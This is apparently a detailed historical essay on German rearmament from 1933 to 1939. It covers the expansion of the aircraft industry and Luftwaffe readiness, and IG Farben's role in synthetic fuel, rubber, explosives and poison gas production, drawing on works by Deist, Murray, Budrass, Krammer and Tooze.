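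Engines were a weakness. According to Deist, Junkers was the only firm that had developed aircraft engines continuously through the 1920s. In September 1934 Major Wolfram von Richthofen, the ministry's head of aircraft development, asked manufacturers to develop a new engine in two years instead of the usual five or six, which Deist says "simply ignored reality". Civil aviation had given German airframe designers steady practice, but most engine makers had fallen behind.

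### Milch's programmes

Milch first wanted 1,000 aircraft for 1933 and 1934. The industry could barely promise that many, and most would have to be trainers. In June 1933 he agreed with the defence ministry on a force of about 600 aircraft in 51 squadrons, 27 of them bomber squadrons, by the autumn of 1935. In July and August he signed orders to form 26 squadrons from July 1934, hidden as far as possible inside civil aviation bodies. Another 29 would follow by October 1935.

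His first long-term programme, dated 1 July 1934, called for 17,015 aircraft by the end of March 1938. Hitler approved 10.5 billion marks for it. Only 6,671 of the aircraft, or 39 per cent, were combat types: 2,225 fighters, 2,188 bombers, 699 dive-bombers and 1,559 reconnaissance aircraft. Most of the rest were for training.

This ratio is a rough measure of what the civilian base lacked. If the airline, the flying schools and Lipetsk had given Germany enough military pilots, Milch could have devoted far more of the programme to bombers and fighters. He also resisted Hitler's demands for a larger and faster expansion, because he knew that the models in production were already out of date and that building more would fill the squadrons with them.

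The industry nearly met its early targets. The plan required monthly output to rise from 72 aircraft in January 1934 to 293 in July 1935, and by the end of 1934 deliveries were 6 per cent short. The Luftwaffe then had 270 bombers, 99 single-seat fighters, 303 reconnaissance aircraft, and about 1,300 trainers and other machines. Those 672 combat aircraft are fewer than the 840 in the production table, so the two sources probably define the category differently. By the same table, German factories had built roughly 17,000 aircraft by the spring of 1938, close to Milch's target, although the ministry had revised the mix of types several times.

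### Money, new plants and the Junkers works

In early June 1933 Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the central bank, told ministers how the government could pay for job creation and rearmament. Arms firms would receive "Mefo" bills, which were promises to pay issued through a shell company. The central bank would exchange the bills for cash, and the debt would stay out of the published budget. That month Albert Kesselring, who ran the air ministry's administration, persuaded Ernst Heinkel to build a new factory near Rostock. It would start with 3,000 workers, three-quarters as many as the whole aircraft industry had employed in January.

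Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, describe other inducements. The state let firms write off new equipment much faster than it wore out, which allowed them to keep profits as hidden reserves. Some firms also expanded by leasing state-owned plants, so they did not have to risk their own capital on buildings that might stand empty once rearmament ended.

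The ministry went further at Junkers, whose founder, Hugo Junkers, had lost control of the company by August 1933. Deist attributes his removal to an "inextricable mixture" of personal, political and financial motives among rival groups in the company and the ministry. Budrass and his co-authors note that the state came to own at least part of Junkers, as well as of Arado, Heinkel and Weser. Milch needed Junkers because it built the Ju 52, a three-engined airliner that could also carry bombs. In August he told Klaus Junkers, the founder's son, that the ministry wanted 179 Ju 52s in 1934 alone.

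The factory at Dessau could build only 18 Ju 52s a year, and only if it built no other model. Koppenberg, a director, helped reorganise production so that smaller firms made the parts and Dessau did the final assembly. Mass production began around the end of 1933. Aircraft makers had guarded their independence, but they began to build one another's designs under licence. Between 1933 and 1945 other firms built 17,552 Junkers aircraft this way.

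In late 1935 the ministry tested how fast it could expand the Arado aircraft works in Brandenburg. In eighteen weeks the factory nearly doubled in size, its workforce tripled, and monthly output rose from 20 aircraft to 120. The main weaknesses were shortages of raw materials and machine tools. But Arado was an aircraft factory in an industry that had received more than two years of heavy state spending, and a civilian plant in January 1933 could not have matched its expansion.

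### The Ju 52 as a bomber

The Ju 52 was the clearest case of a civil aircraft that became a bomber. At the end of 1934, all 270 of the Luftwaffe's bombers were either Ju 52s or Dornier Do 11s, which the army had chosen in 1932. According to Deist, Richthofen's guiding principle in this phase was that it was better to have a mediocre aircraft at once than to wait for a good one.

Converting the Ju 52 airliner into a bomber saved the years a new design would have taken. Bomber squadrons could form and practise while engineers worked on better aircraft, and factories learned to organise mass production on a type that already flew well. The ministry kept ordering Ju 52s after it had judged them obsolete as bombers, because stopping production would have meant closing factories until the replacement aircraft were ready.

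Converting the Ju 52 airliner into an auxiliary bomber saved time in 1934 but did not produce a good bomber. Airliner designers have little reason to include defensive guns or enough speed to escape a fighter. Murray judged that the Ju 52 was not adequate as a bomber "in any respect". Its crews pressed for a replacement, so the ministry rushed three new bombers into production before it had finished evaluating them. None of the three was fully satisfactory, and one, the Junkers Ju 86, was almost useless.

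The Spanish Civil War, which began in July 1936, tested the Ju 52 as a bomber. Germany sent aircraft and crews, later known as the Condor Legion, to help the Nationalist rebels. The Ju 52 soon proved limited in that role, and by 1937 the Germans had brought in purpose-built bombers. It then went back to carrying people and cargo, the job it was designed for, and remained the Luftwaffe's main transport aircraft throughout the Second World War.

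### Were the He 111 and Do 17 disguised airliners?

The Heinkel He 111 and the Dornier Do 17 were the two most successful of the new bombers. Heinkel designed the He 111 as a medium bomber from the outset, according to a separate account on Weapons and Warfare, although both aircraft have a reputation as airliners in disguise. The He 111's military prototype flew early in 1935, and Germany then announced a civil transport version first, as cover for the bomber.

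The Do 17 more plausibly began as a civil aircraft. According to the same account, Dornier built it in 1934 as a fast six-seat mail plane for Lufthansa. The airline found it uneconomic, and it became a bomber only because the head of an air ministry department intervened. The military version flew in 1935.

Dornier may well have designed the Do 17 with both the airline and the air force in mind, so the story that it became a bomber by luck deserves some suspicion. An aircraft with so few seats was an odd choice for an airline that needed to earn money. Deist also lists the Do 17 among the medium bombers already in development while Ju 52s and Do 11s were filling the first squadrons.

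Even if the mail-plane story is true, Dornier produced the design after the air ministry had taken charge of all German aviation. Neither aircraft was left over from the civil aviation of the 1920s. That period contributed design teams with experience of fast, streamlined metal airframes, but the teams still needed about two years of public funding to produce a prototype bomber. The Luftwaffe did not re-equip its units on a large scale until 1937.

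### When did the factories become efficient?

Until 1937 the aircraft industry expanded mostly by adding workers and buildings. It then also began to get more from each worker. Using the annual audits of seven firms that together made up about half of the industry, Budrass, Scherner and Streb found that value added per manual worker rose by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939. Growth then slowed to 9.2 per cent in 1940, 6 per cent in 1941 and less than 4 per cent in each of the next two years. Most of the improvement in aircraft factories therefore came before Albert Speer became armaments minister in 1942. The study aimed to correct the belief that he had caused a sudden production miracle.

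They give two main reasons. The first was a change in contracts. Until the spring of 1937 the ministry paid firms their costs plus a percentage, so a firm that wasted labour earned more. Under the new contracts the ministry fixed the price in advance, and a firm that cut its costs could keep part of the saving.

The second was a decision in 1938 to concentrate much of the industry on one bomber, the Junkers Ju 88. A factory needs fewer hours for each aircraft as it builds more of the same type. Three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 working hours for each Ju 88 in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. Individual workers' experience cannot explain most of this drop, because Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its staff every year. Budrass and colleagues conclude that it was managers who learned, and that they divided the work into simpler steps and introduced assembly lines.

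Richthofen had described the same effect in a doctoral thesis in 1929, but he could study only the tiny production runs of the time. Luft Hansa's orders were too small to produce the learning that the audits record, which required building hundreds of copies of one aircraft.

Murray describes the same years more harshly, citing waste, obsolete methods and constantly changing plans. One programme for 1939 called for 7,095 combat aircraft, but the factories delivered 4,733. Ernst Udet, a famous fighter pilot whom Göring had put in charge of aircraft development, insisted that the Ju 88 also be able to dive-bomb. That demand and thousands of other design changes raised its weight from 7 tons to 12 and delayed production by at least a year. The two accounts are compatible if productivity was rising quickly from a low level. The audit study's growth rates start in 1938, so they cannot show whether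 the first expansion was efficient.

### The air force announced in 1935

When Germany made the Luftwaffe public in March 1935, it had over 1,800 aircraft and 20,000 personnel, according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*. Deist puts the total at about 2,500 aircraft but says only 800 of them could have fought. The factories had built more than 2,300 aircraft in 1933 and 1934, so his total is plausible if it counts every aircraft, including trainers. On either total, fewer than half of the aircraft were fit for combat, and most of the bombers among them were slow or unpleasant to fly.

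Göring described this force as defensive, and *German Air Force*, a press report from that month in Papers Past, reports that he denied planning an offensive air arm. But at the end of 1934 his squadrons had nearly three bombers for every single-seat fighter.

Weapons and Warfare's *Dornier Do.19* wrongly credits the figure of 20,000 men to the Russian training centre at Lipetsk and the gliding and sport-flying movements. Lipetsk and the Sportflug schools together trained only about 600 pilots and observers. Deist counts 900 flying officers, 200 anti-aircraft officers and about 17,000 other ranks in the spring of 1935, so most of these men cannot have been pilots. The army and navy had transferred 228 officers and about 1,600 other men by October 1933, and their schools and units trained the Luftwaffe's recruits until 1935. Young civilian pilots joined the officer corps in large numbers at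 the start of 1934.

The former civilians and Lipetsk graduates were still important as instructors and unit leaders, but the force quickly outgrew them. It had just over 6,000 officers at the end of 1937 and more than 15,000 in August 1939, when it also had 370,000 other ranks. Its senior commanders came from the army, and none had led a large air unit, because Germany had not had one since 1918.

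### Crews and aircraft fit to fight in 1938

The best evidence on readiness comes from the summer of 1938, when Hitler was preparing to attack Czechoslovakia. On 1 August only 57 per cent of the Luftwaffe's aircraft were fit to fly. The rate was 49 per cent for bombers and 70 per cent for fighters. The crews were similarly unready, according to figures reproduced on ibiblio.

| Type of unit | Crews authorised | Fully operational | Partly operational |
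|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 1,409 | 378 | 411 |
| Fighter | 938 | 537 | 364 |
| Dive-bomber | 300 | 80 | 123 |
| Transport | 117 | 10 | 17 |
| All units, including types not listed | 3,714 | 1,432 | 1,145 |

More than five years after the expansion began, the Luftwaffe had just over a quarter of the fully trained bomber crews it needed. For fighters, the share was 57 per cent. The shortage in transport units is surprising, since German civil aviation was best at flying passengers and freight. Perhaps the Luftwaffe gave combat units priority for trained men and expected to fill the transport units at mobilisation.

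Much of the trouble came from the change to new aircraft. Murray reports high accident rates during the transition, which continued into the summer of 1938, but gives no counts. Spare parts were also short. Experts had recommended devoting 20 to 30 per cent of production to spares, but Göring refused because he wanted as many complete aircraft as possible to impress Hitler. The depots held spare engines equal to only 4 or 5 per cent of those in service. By late September the Luftwaffe had made many more aircraft ready, but only by drastically cutting flying and training.

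Airline experience helped the air force with navigation, but less than one might expect. Murray thinks the airlines' long-distance and instrument flying clearly benefited the air force. Yet in March 1939 Kesselring, by then a senior air commander, doubted that an average bomber crew could hit its target with any accuracy at night or in bad weather. To help such crews, the Luftwaffe's scientists had to develop radio-beam guidance, which no airline route had required.

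Some skills came only from war, and no civilian activity could have supplied them. Before 1937 the Luftwaffe had no working method for attacking enemy troops close to friendly ones. Richthofen, by then chief of staff of the Condor Legion, developed one in Spain against considerable opposition. He set up radio links between the ground and the air, agreed recognition signals and sent air officers to serve with front-line troops. These methods made the Luftwaffe very useful to the army in 1939.

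### Three conversion times

Germany formed its first air units within a few months of Hitler taking office. By the summer of 1933, Milch controlled the military sections of five civilian flying schools and a few squadrons disguised as aerial advertising companies. Weapons and Warfare attributes this quick start to long preparation by the army and navy, so converting a purely civilian base would have taken longer. The first regular squadrons were due from July 1934, about eighteen months after Hitler took office.

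Germany took about two years to build an air force that could deter other governments by making them cautious, and at least five to build one that could match them in a fight. By early 1935 the Luftwaffe had up to 800 usable combat aircraft and was already affecting diplomacy, largely because foreigners overestimated it. It had less effect on the two countries that Knauss had in mind. Murray thinks that Hitler's non-aggression pact with Poland in 1934 did more than the bombers to keep Germany safe. After a war game in April 1936, the Luftwaffe's own staff judged their force inferior to the French air force. According to Murray, the Luftwaffe began to realise its potential in 1938, the year of the crew shortages.

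Germany went to war six years and seven months after Hitler became chancellor. On 2 September 1939 the Luftwaffe had 3,609 first-line aircraft, or 4,161 including transports, according to HyperWar Foundation figures. It had solved most of the problems it faced the previous summer. That May, its intelligence staff had rated it the best prepared air force in Europe in every respect, according to a later chapter of Murray's book on ibiblio.

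That judgement was sound for a short war fought alongside the army against Germany's neighbours. General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air fleet would have had to attack Britain, warned in the same month that he would not have a single division fully trained for the task that summer. The Luftwaffe also entered the war without enough reserves for a long one, because its leaders had sent nearly all production to front-line units.

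## How quickly did the chemical industry turn to war production?

The army could almost immediately buy chemicals that already had civilian customers, but new plants for fuel, rubber, explosives and gas took years, and the state had to guarantee their sales or pay for their construction. The Luftwaffe's bombers needed petrol and rubber tyres, and Germany had little crude oil and no natural rubber. In 1933 IG Farben could make petrol from coal, though only at a loss, and was learning to make synthetic rubber. It also owned the ammonia works that explosives depended on and employed chemists who could make poison gas.

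### Petrol from coal

Coal and petrol both consist mainly of carbon, but petrol contains much more hydrogen. In 1913 the German chemist Friedrich Bergius patented a way to force hydrogen into coal. A hydrogenation plant mixes coal into a slurry and heats it to 400–600°C with hydrogen at 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure. A catalyst speeds the reaction, and the plant distils the resulting liquid into fuel.

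Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* (1978) traces IG Farben's success with hydrogenation to its earlier work on ammonia, which had taught the company to make cheap hydrogen from coal, run large plants at high pressure and use catalysts. According to Stranges's *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, IG Farben bought Bergius's patent, and its chemist Matthias Pier developed sulphur-tolerant catalysts. In June 1926 Carl Bosch, the head of the company, decided to build a large hydrogenation plant at its existing ammonia works at Leuna, near Merseburg. The first tank wagon of petrol left Leuna in 1927, according to BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*. Engineers spent the next five years improving the process, so most of the slow development work was over before Hitler took office.

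In 1923 Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented another method, which turned coal into gas and then the gas into liquid fuel. It produced good diesel oil but poor petrol, so the Luftwaffe had little use for it.

### The price guarantee of December 1933

Synthetic petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol, according to Krammer. In April 1930 the government raised the duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 marks a ton, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*, but Leuna still lost money. A witness at IG Farben's post-war trial testified that the company had to limit Leuna's output to 100,000 tons for financial reasons (Mazal Library, online).

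The Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court, tried IG Farben's directors in 1947 and 1948. According to the trial record, a prosecutor suggested that the company had lost more than 300 million marks by 1933, about half of its nominal capital. Heinrich Bütefisch, a director in charge of fuel, replied that IG Farben had recovered 150 million by selling patents and know-how. His figure is plausible, because Krammer reports that Standard Oil of New Jersey promised $30 million of its shares, or about 125 million marks, in return for details of the process.

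IG Farben sought state help before the Nazis came to power, negotiating over guarantees with the government of Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor. Nazi newspapers were attacking synthetic fuel, so in 1932 Bütefisch and a colleague also visited Hitler, who promised them his support.

IG Farben and the economics ministry signed a ten-year agreement on 14 December 1933. The company would expand Leuna to 350,000 tons a year by the end of 1935, and the state would guarantee the price and volume of sales. IG Farben had to hand over any profit above an agreed level. Bütefisch testified that the ministry wanted to save scarce foreign currency. That motive was real, but the army soon took an interest too. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, its head of ordnance met Bütefisch and other IG Farben managers in October 1934 to discuss fuel supplies in a war.

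The guarantee cost the treasury very little. Bütefisch recalled that IG Farben received about 6 million marks under it and later paid back 91 million in excess profits. German drivers bore much of the cost, because the duty on imported petrol, which had reached about 271 marks a ton by December 1936, kept prices high. Peter Hayes's *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* cites evidence that IG Farben had still not recovered its fuel costs by 1945. Both accounts can be true, since the company had spent heavily on experiments before the agreement began.

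### Did the firms have a choice?

Other firms needed more pressure. In September 1934 the economics ministry forced the main brown-coal producers to form and finance a new company, Brabag, that would build synthetic fuel plants. IG Farben co-founded Brabag and licensed its patents to the company.

Historians disagree about how typical such coercion was. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argue that the regime mostly offered inducements that firms could refuse without penalty. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls this a half-truth. He points to Brabag, the forced sale of Junkers and the 1937 near-confiscation of private iron-ore fields, which frightened managers who were never directly threatened. In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that the state would take over business if private firms failed to carry out his economic plan. The state also controlled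 building materials, machinery and labour, so a firm could not easily invest its profits in projects the regime did not want.

The petrol agreement fits Buchheim and Scherner's account well because IG Farben had asked for it, while Brabag fits Hayes's. In both cases private firms had the technical knowledge, but the government had to pay, protect or threaten them before they would use it on a large scale.

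### The Four-Year Plan and Carl Krauch

In 1936 Hitler gave Göring control of a Four-Year Plan to free Germany from imported raw materials. Göring promised complete independence in fuel within eighteen months. The plan included ten new hydrogenation plants at a cost of 1,150 million marks, about half of it from private sources. Production of natural and synthetic oil was to rise from 1.4 million tons in 1936 to 4.3 million in 1940.

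Carl Krauch, an IG Farben director who had helped run its ammonia and fuel business, joined Göring's staff to plan chemical production. In 1938 he became Göring's plenipotentiary for the chemical industry while keeping his position at the company. IG Farben grew into the largest company in Europe during these preparations for war, according to German History in Documents and Images. Hayes contrasts Krauch with his mentor, Bosch, who held liberal economic views and opposed the Nazis. Yet Bosch had built up the technology and staff that made Krauch useful to the regime.

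Krauch's two roles gave him a conflict of interest, since IG Farben owned the hydrogenation process that the plan favoured. Krammer thinks the company's influence mattered. But there were also good technical reasons to choose hydrogenation. It could produce aviation petrol, which the Fischer-Tropsch process could not, and it made better use of Germany's plentiful brown coal.

The plan soon ran short of steel, workers and private capital. In July 1938 officials replaced it with a version that gave more weight to war production and cut the fuel target by 15 per cent. Fuel output in 1940 fell about 5 per cent short of the lower target and roughly a fifth short of the original.

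When war began in September 1939, Germany's synthetic fuel plants could make 1,467,000 tons a year, about two-fifths of the 3,729,000 tons that the plants finished or begun by then were designed to make. The most optimistic German estimate was that available motor fuel would last 5.2 months and diesel 3.2 months. Krammer puts the state's fuel reserve at 4 million barrels in one passage and 4 million tons in another. The figure in barrels must be the right one, because the hobby site Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption* lists less than a million tons of aviation fuel, petrol and diesel in stock at the end of 1939.

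Although Germany had the largest chemical industry in Europe, IG Farben also depended on American help for its aviation fuel. High-performance engines needed petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops fuel from igniting too early. In 1944 the company wrote that it could make this additive only because Americans had set up plants for it shortly before the war and shared their experience.

Synthetic fuel later became essential to the German war effort, though estimates of its share depend on which oil is included. Petroleum's *Synthetic Fuels in Germany* (1946) gives 3,456,000 tons from the two processes in 1943, or 56 per cent of total production. *German Developments in the Production of Synthetic Liquid Fuels* gives 29 per cent for late 1943 and early 1944, because its total includes oil from Romania and Hungary.

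### Synthetic rubber

IG Farben also made its synthetic rubber, Buna, from coal, which it turned into acetylene gas, then butadiene, then rubber. It had worked on one version of the process since 1928, according to Evonik's company history *A very special synthetic rubber*. Army ordnance and the economics ministry met with IG Farben many times about rubber between 1933 and 1935, and state subsidies paid for a larger programme in 1936 and 1937.

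Despite this early start, Germany made only 5,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1938 and imported 92,000 tons of natural rubber. The figures below, in thousands of tons, come from Panzerworld.

| Year | Synthetic rubber made | Natural rubber imported | New rubber used at home or exported (not reclaimed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 5 | 92 | 102 |
| 1939 | 22 | 77 | 96 |
| 1940 | 40 | 17 | 72 |
| 1941 | 69 | 27 | 89 |
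| 1942 | 98 | 25 | 124 |
| 1943 | 117 | 7 | 116 |

In 1940, the first full year of war, the new synthetic rubber plants could not replace the lost imports. Germany managed by using less new rubber and reclaiming 43,000 tons from old products. Synthetic production did not match the country's pre-war use of new rubber until 1943, ten years after the first talks with the army.

Rubber output in 1943 was only about 15 per cent above the amount of new rubber Germany had used in 1938, so the trial record's claim that the planned volume was far beyond peacetime needs seems doubtful. The record's argument about cost is stronger. Natural rubber was readily available from abroad, so a government without military aims would have had little reason to subsidise so much synthetic rubber.

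IG Farben also used the rubber programme to justify a new works at Auschwitz, which never produced any rubber. The company began building it in 1941 with the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, using prisoners as forced labourers. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Community of Interests of Dye-making Corporations plc (IG Farben)* estimates that 25,000 of them died on the building site, in the company's camp or in the gas chambers nearby.

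### Nitrogen and explosives

Nitrogen production needed the least conversion, since IG Farben's ammonia works could sell to the army as easily as to farmers. But the company had to build more plants to turn ammonia into nitric acid, which explosives makers used. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, IG Farben increased Germany's nitric acid capacity many times before 1939.

IG Farben also made all of Germany's methanol, an ordinary industrial chemical that went into the most powerful explosives, and all of its diglycol, which replaced nitroglycerine in gunpowder. In February 1939 army ordnance calculated that five IG Farben works could supply enough diglycol for 50,000 tons of powder a month. Germany's output of powder and other propellants during the war averaged about 14,000 tons a month. If the army's figure is right, chemical works could supply diglycol much faster than powder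 factories could use it.

Those factories were mostly new, and the state paid for many of them. In 1934 the war ministry bought a dormant company called Montan and used it to acquire land and own factories on the army's behalf. A private firm built and ran each plant under a lease. Listing the plants in Montan's accounts hid the army's ownership, and the private firms could profit without risking their own capital. By 1942 Montan controlled 108 businesses with 180,000 employees and 4.5 billion marks of invested capital.

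Dynamit AG, the largest explosives maker, ran many of these plants. IG Farben owned 51 per cent of it, according to the Allied intelligence report *Explosive Summary of Capacity and Production in Germany* (Miller, Lawson and Castner, 1945). Dynamit AG directed about forty plants, according to another Allied report, *Dynamit A.G. Troisdorf* (Fogler and Curtis, 1945). The private company provided managers and methods for factories that the army owned.

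The programme succeeded in building up stocks. Germany had about 187,000 tons of powder in store by 1939, and its forces used an average of 3,000 tons a month in 1940. At that rate the stock would have lasted more than five years, compared with a few months for fuel. Consumption rose to 5,000 tons a month in 1941. Over the whole war, Germany produced 977,500 tons of explosives and 974,000 tons of propellant, compared with 510,000 and 285,000 tons in the First World War. Miller and colleagues put Germany's total output at only a third to a half of the American figure.

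### Poison gas

Most of Germany's poison gas also came from new plants. Of 24 production sites built or planned, private companies ran five directly. Four of those were at IG Farben works in Ludwigshafen and Uerdingen, where the ingredients were already available. The army and private firms jointly set up the other 19 through Montan. Many of the 24 never produced anything.

The mustard gas factory at Ammendorf, near Halle, is the best-documented case. Two chemical firms founded an operating company, Orgacid, in November 1934, and the army sent its first preliminary orders within three weeks. Montan bought the land in June 1935. In September the army signed a contract under which the firms would act on its behalf but deal with outsiders in their own names. The plant's roofs had to withstand fire bombs. It stood beside an existing chlorine works, a sports field, an inn and houses, which helped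 disguise it.

The Ammendorf factory started making ingredients in May 1937 and mustard gas in May 1938, three and a half years after Orgacid was founded. That September, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, the managers tried to reach maximum output, and the factory had a series of accidents. It produced as much as 572 tons a month early in the war and 25,976 tons in all, or 86 per cent of Germany's mustard gas.

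German firms had made mustard gas in bulk in 1917 and still knew how. Ammendorf took so long partly because the army wanted a separate, secret and bomb-resistant factory and was not yet at war. Converting existing works in an emergency would probably have been quicker, but the army would still have needed weapons to put the gas in. It built most of its specialised stations for filling them from the mid-1930s onwards.

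The prosecution at Nuremberg claimed that IG Farben made 95 per cent of Germany's poison gas in 1943 (text preserved by the Mazal Library). That may be true of 1943, when Orgacid's factory at Ammendorf was producing little, but it is misleading for the war as a whole. Orgacid belonged to other companies, and the Ammendorf factory made more than a third of the 69,500 tons of gas that Germany produced.

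### Nerve agents from pesticide research

In 1934 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben's Elberfeld works, began looking for a substance to kill aphids. Nobody had asked him for a weapon, but by the end of 1936 his research had produced tabun, the first of the nerve agents, which are far more lethal than the gases of the First World War. The army learned of the discovery and began laboratory tests, followed by field trials in 1939. In 1938 Schrader's research produced a second, more powerful agent, sarin.

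Earlier limits on gas would not have caught this work. The Versailles disclosure rule covered only wartime substances, and an inspector at Elberfeld in 1934 would have found a real pesticide laboratory. Until Schrader tested his new compounds, even he did not know that one of them would interest the army.

Large-scale production took much longer. Montan began buying land at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, in 1940, and an IG Farben subsidiary called Anorgana ran the factory there, a connection BASF acknowledges in *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B*. Tabun production started in June 1942, at least five and a half years after its discovery. By January 1945 Dyhernfurth had made 12,753 tons of tabun and loaded it into shells and bombs, which Germany never used in battle.

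### Planned and achieved output

Products with large civilian markets came much closer to their targets than products with only a military use.

| Product and place | Planned or rated output | Achieved output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuel, all plants | 3.7 million tons a year, from plants finished or begun by September 1939 | 3.5 million tons in 1943 |
| Rubber at Schkopau, the largest plant | 72,000 tons a year | 68,000 tons in 1943 |
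| Tabun at Dyhernfurth | 1,000 tons a month in 1944 | An average of about 400 tons a month, 1942 to 1945 |
| Sarin at Falkenhagen, east of Berlin | 500 tons a month from mid-1945 | None; a test plant elsewhere made half a ton |
| A new incendiary chemical at Falkenhagen | 50 tons a month | 22 tons in total |

The Schkopau figures come from *Synthetic Rubber Plant*, an Allied intelligence report. Timing explains part of the pattern, since the army started the sarin plant only in September 1943 and abandoned the site in February 1945 as Soviet troops approached. But work on the incendiary began in November 1938 and cost more than 60 million marks. IG Farben had run large hydrogenation equipment since 1927, while the engineers at Falkenhagen had no comparable civilian plant to learn from.

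Conversion times varied in a similar way. Plants making ammonia, methanol and chlorine could keep making the same product and sell it to a new customer. The best evidence of how quickly an existing works could change products is still Bayer's six-week switch to TNT in the First World War, because after 1933 the army usually preferred to build new plants. Expanding Leuna took two years, and the factories at Ammendorf and Dyhernfurth took two to four years to build and start up.

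### Why the knowledge outlasted the plants

Most of the plants that supplied Germany's war were built after 1933, so Allied inspectors could not have closed them in the 1920s. But Germany already had the chemists and their methods, and companies could pass the methods on. IG Farben licensed hydrogenation to Brabag. It also gave its rubber patents free of charge to a new company at Hüls, in the Ruhr region, in return for access to any improvements.

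Siegfried Glupe, who developed the process for making the incendiary, shows how much one specialist could do with such knowledge. He developed the process in a laboratory at Haber's former institute in Berlin, and a larger test plant followed at Gottow. He then built the factory at Falkenhagen and another at Stulln, in Bavaria. When the Soviet army neared Falkenhagen, trains carried equipment to Stulln. British investigators later judged that, with this equipment, Stulln could have made about as much of the chemical as Falkenhagen had.

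During the war, however, knowledge was no substitute for a working plant. Allied bombers attacked the synthetic fuel works in 1944, and aviation fuel production fell to 1,105,000 tons that year, from 1,917,000 in 1943. The raids also cut nitrogen output, which led to shortages of munitions, fertiliser and synthetic rubber, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*. The chemical industry had been able to expand quickly because its products shared ingredients and sites, but for the same reason the loss of one works could stop production of several of them.

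The Allies banned synthetic fuel production in Germany in July 1945 and later broke up IG Farben. Their investigators had already begun to collect its technical records, which eventually filled 306 reels of microfilm. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, researchers at Texas A&M University studied those records to see whether the United States could use the German methods to make fuel from its own coal.

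## How much did the hidden base matter compared with money and political will?

Historians disagree about what enabled Germany to fight a major war by 1939. Ian Johnson gives most weight to the secret military work in the Soviet Union. Historians of the aircraft industry, among them Edward Homze, Lutz Budrass and Williamson Murray, stress how weak the industry was in 1933 and how much the state then invested in it. The economic historian Adam Tooze concentrates on the scale of military spending and the shortages that limited it. None of them treats the airline or the flying clubs as the main cause.

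### The case for the secret bases

Johnson argues in War on the Rocks that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of Soviet-German cooperation. He went further in 2021, telling the University of Notre Dame that without the bases Germany "wouldn't have had modern tanks or planes at all". His book *Faustian Bargain*, published that year, draws on 23 archives in five countries. *The Soviet-German Exchange*, a review of the book in Origins, identifies technology as the most significant part of the partnership.

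Johnson's evidence is strongest for tanks, which had no close civilian equivalent. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. sent engineers to a joint base at Kazan, 800 kilometres east of Moscow. He traces the Panzer I through IV, which made up most of Germany's wartime tank production, to their work there.

The same argument does not hold for aircraft, because most of the machines that the Luftwaffe flew in 1939 did not descend from prototypes tested at Lipetsk, the secret airfield in Russia. At the end of 1934, the Luftwaffe's single-seat fighters were Arado 64 and 65 biplanes, as obsolete as its bombers, according to Weapons and Warfare. Firms developed the designs for the bombers of 1939 with the new air ministry's money. Lipetsk gave Germany practised fighter pilots and engineers who had tested weapons in the air, which probably saved time. Without it, Germany could still have had modern aircraft,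 but later or with less capable crews.

Johnson also argues, more convincingly, that by building and testing a few prototypes, the Reichswehr kept up with foreign technology for a fraction of what other armed forces paid. On this view, the secret work made the later spending more effective, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

### The case for later investment

Murray's account on ibiblio describes the aircraft makers of 1933 as almost bankrupt and divided by quarrels. The army had kept about 180 officers with experience of the last air war. Murray does credit subsidies to civil aviation with helping the industry survive. By 1927 German airlines flew greater distances with more passengers than the French, British and Italian airlines combined. But this traffic supported only a few thousand jobs in aircraft factories, because a few hundred airliners could carry all the passengers.

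If state investment was decisive, most of the industry's growth should have come after 1933 and in new plants, and the records show that it did. *Bombers and Bread* (Chambon, 2026) uses a secret list of the firms that the Reich Statistics Office surveyed about aircraft production. The list covers 30 plants in 1933 and 88 in 1938. The Statistics Office counted 8,357 workers at the end of June 1933 and 14,811 that December, so the workforce was growing quickly within months of Hitler taking office.

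Chambon also finds that from 1934 unemployment fell faster in districts that had an aircraft supplier in 1933 than it did elsewhere. In state-level data, which run to 1938, the effect is no longer detectable after 1936, by which time Germany had reached full employment. He estimates that military spending could explain about a third of the national fall in unemployment between 1932 and 1936, though he calls this a rough calculation. His results suggest that the Depression helped the regime rearm quickly. The state could hire idle workers in 1934 without taking them from other employers, which it could no longer do by 1937.

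### Rearmament spending by year

On 8 February 1933 Hitler told his ministers that the next five years must be devoted to rearmament, and that they should judge every public job scheme by whether rearmament needed it. The budget soon shifted toward rearmament. The annual figures below come from *Populo Spring 2019*, a student journal. The last column gives the shares in Tooze's book *The Wages of Destruction*, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Hitler's American dream*.

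| Year | Military spending (billion marks) | Gross national product (billion marks) | Share | Share according to Tooze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 1.9 | 59 | 3% | 1% |
| 1934 | 4.1 | 67 | 6% | – |
| 1935 | 6.0 | 74 | 8% | 10% |
| 1936 | 10.8 | 83 | 13% | – |
| 1937 | 11.7 | 93 | 13% | – |
| 1938 | 17.2 | 105 | 17% | 20% |
| 1939 | 30.0 | 130 | 23% | – |

Tooze's shares start lower and end higher. If he divided by national income, which is smaller than gross national product, that would help explain his higher figures for 1935 and 1938 but not his lower one for 1933. The sources may also count the hidden Mefo bills differently or use different twelve-month periods. In both series, the military share rose at least fivefold in five years. According to the review, Tooze considers the shift between 1933 and 1935 larger than any that a capitalist state had made in peacetime.

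Air force spending grew even faster. Chambon puts it at 60 million marks in 1932 and about 3 billion in 1936, a fiftyfold increase. His 1932 figure is six times the yearly budget Helm Speidel remembered for the army's secret air inspectorate, so it probably covers more than that office.

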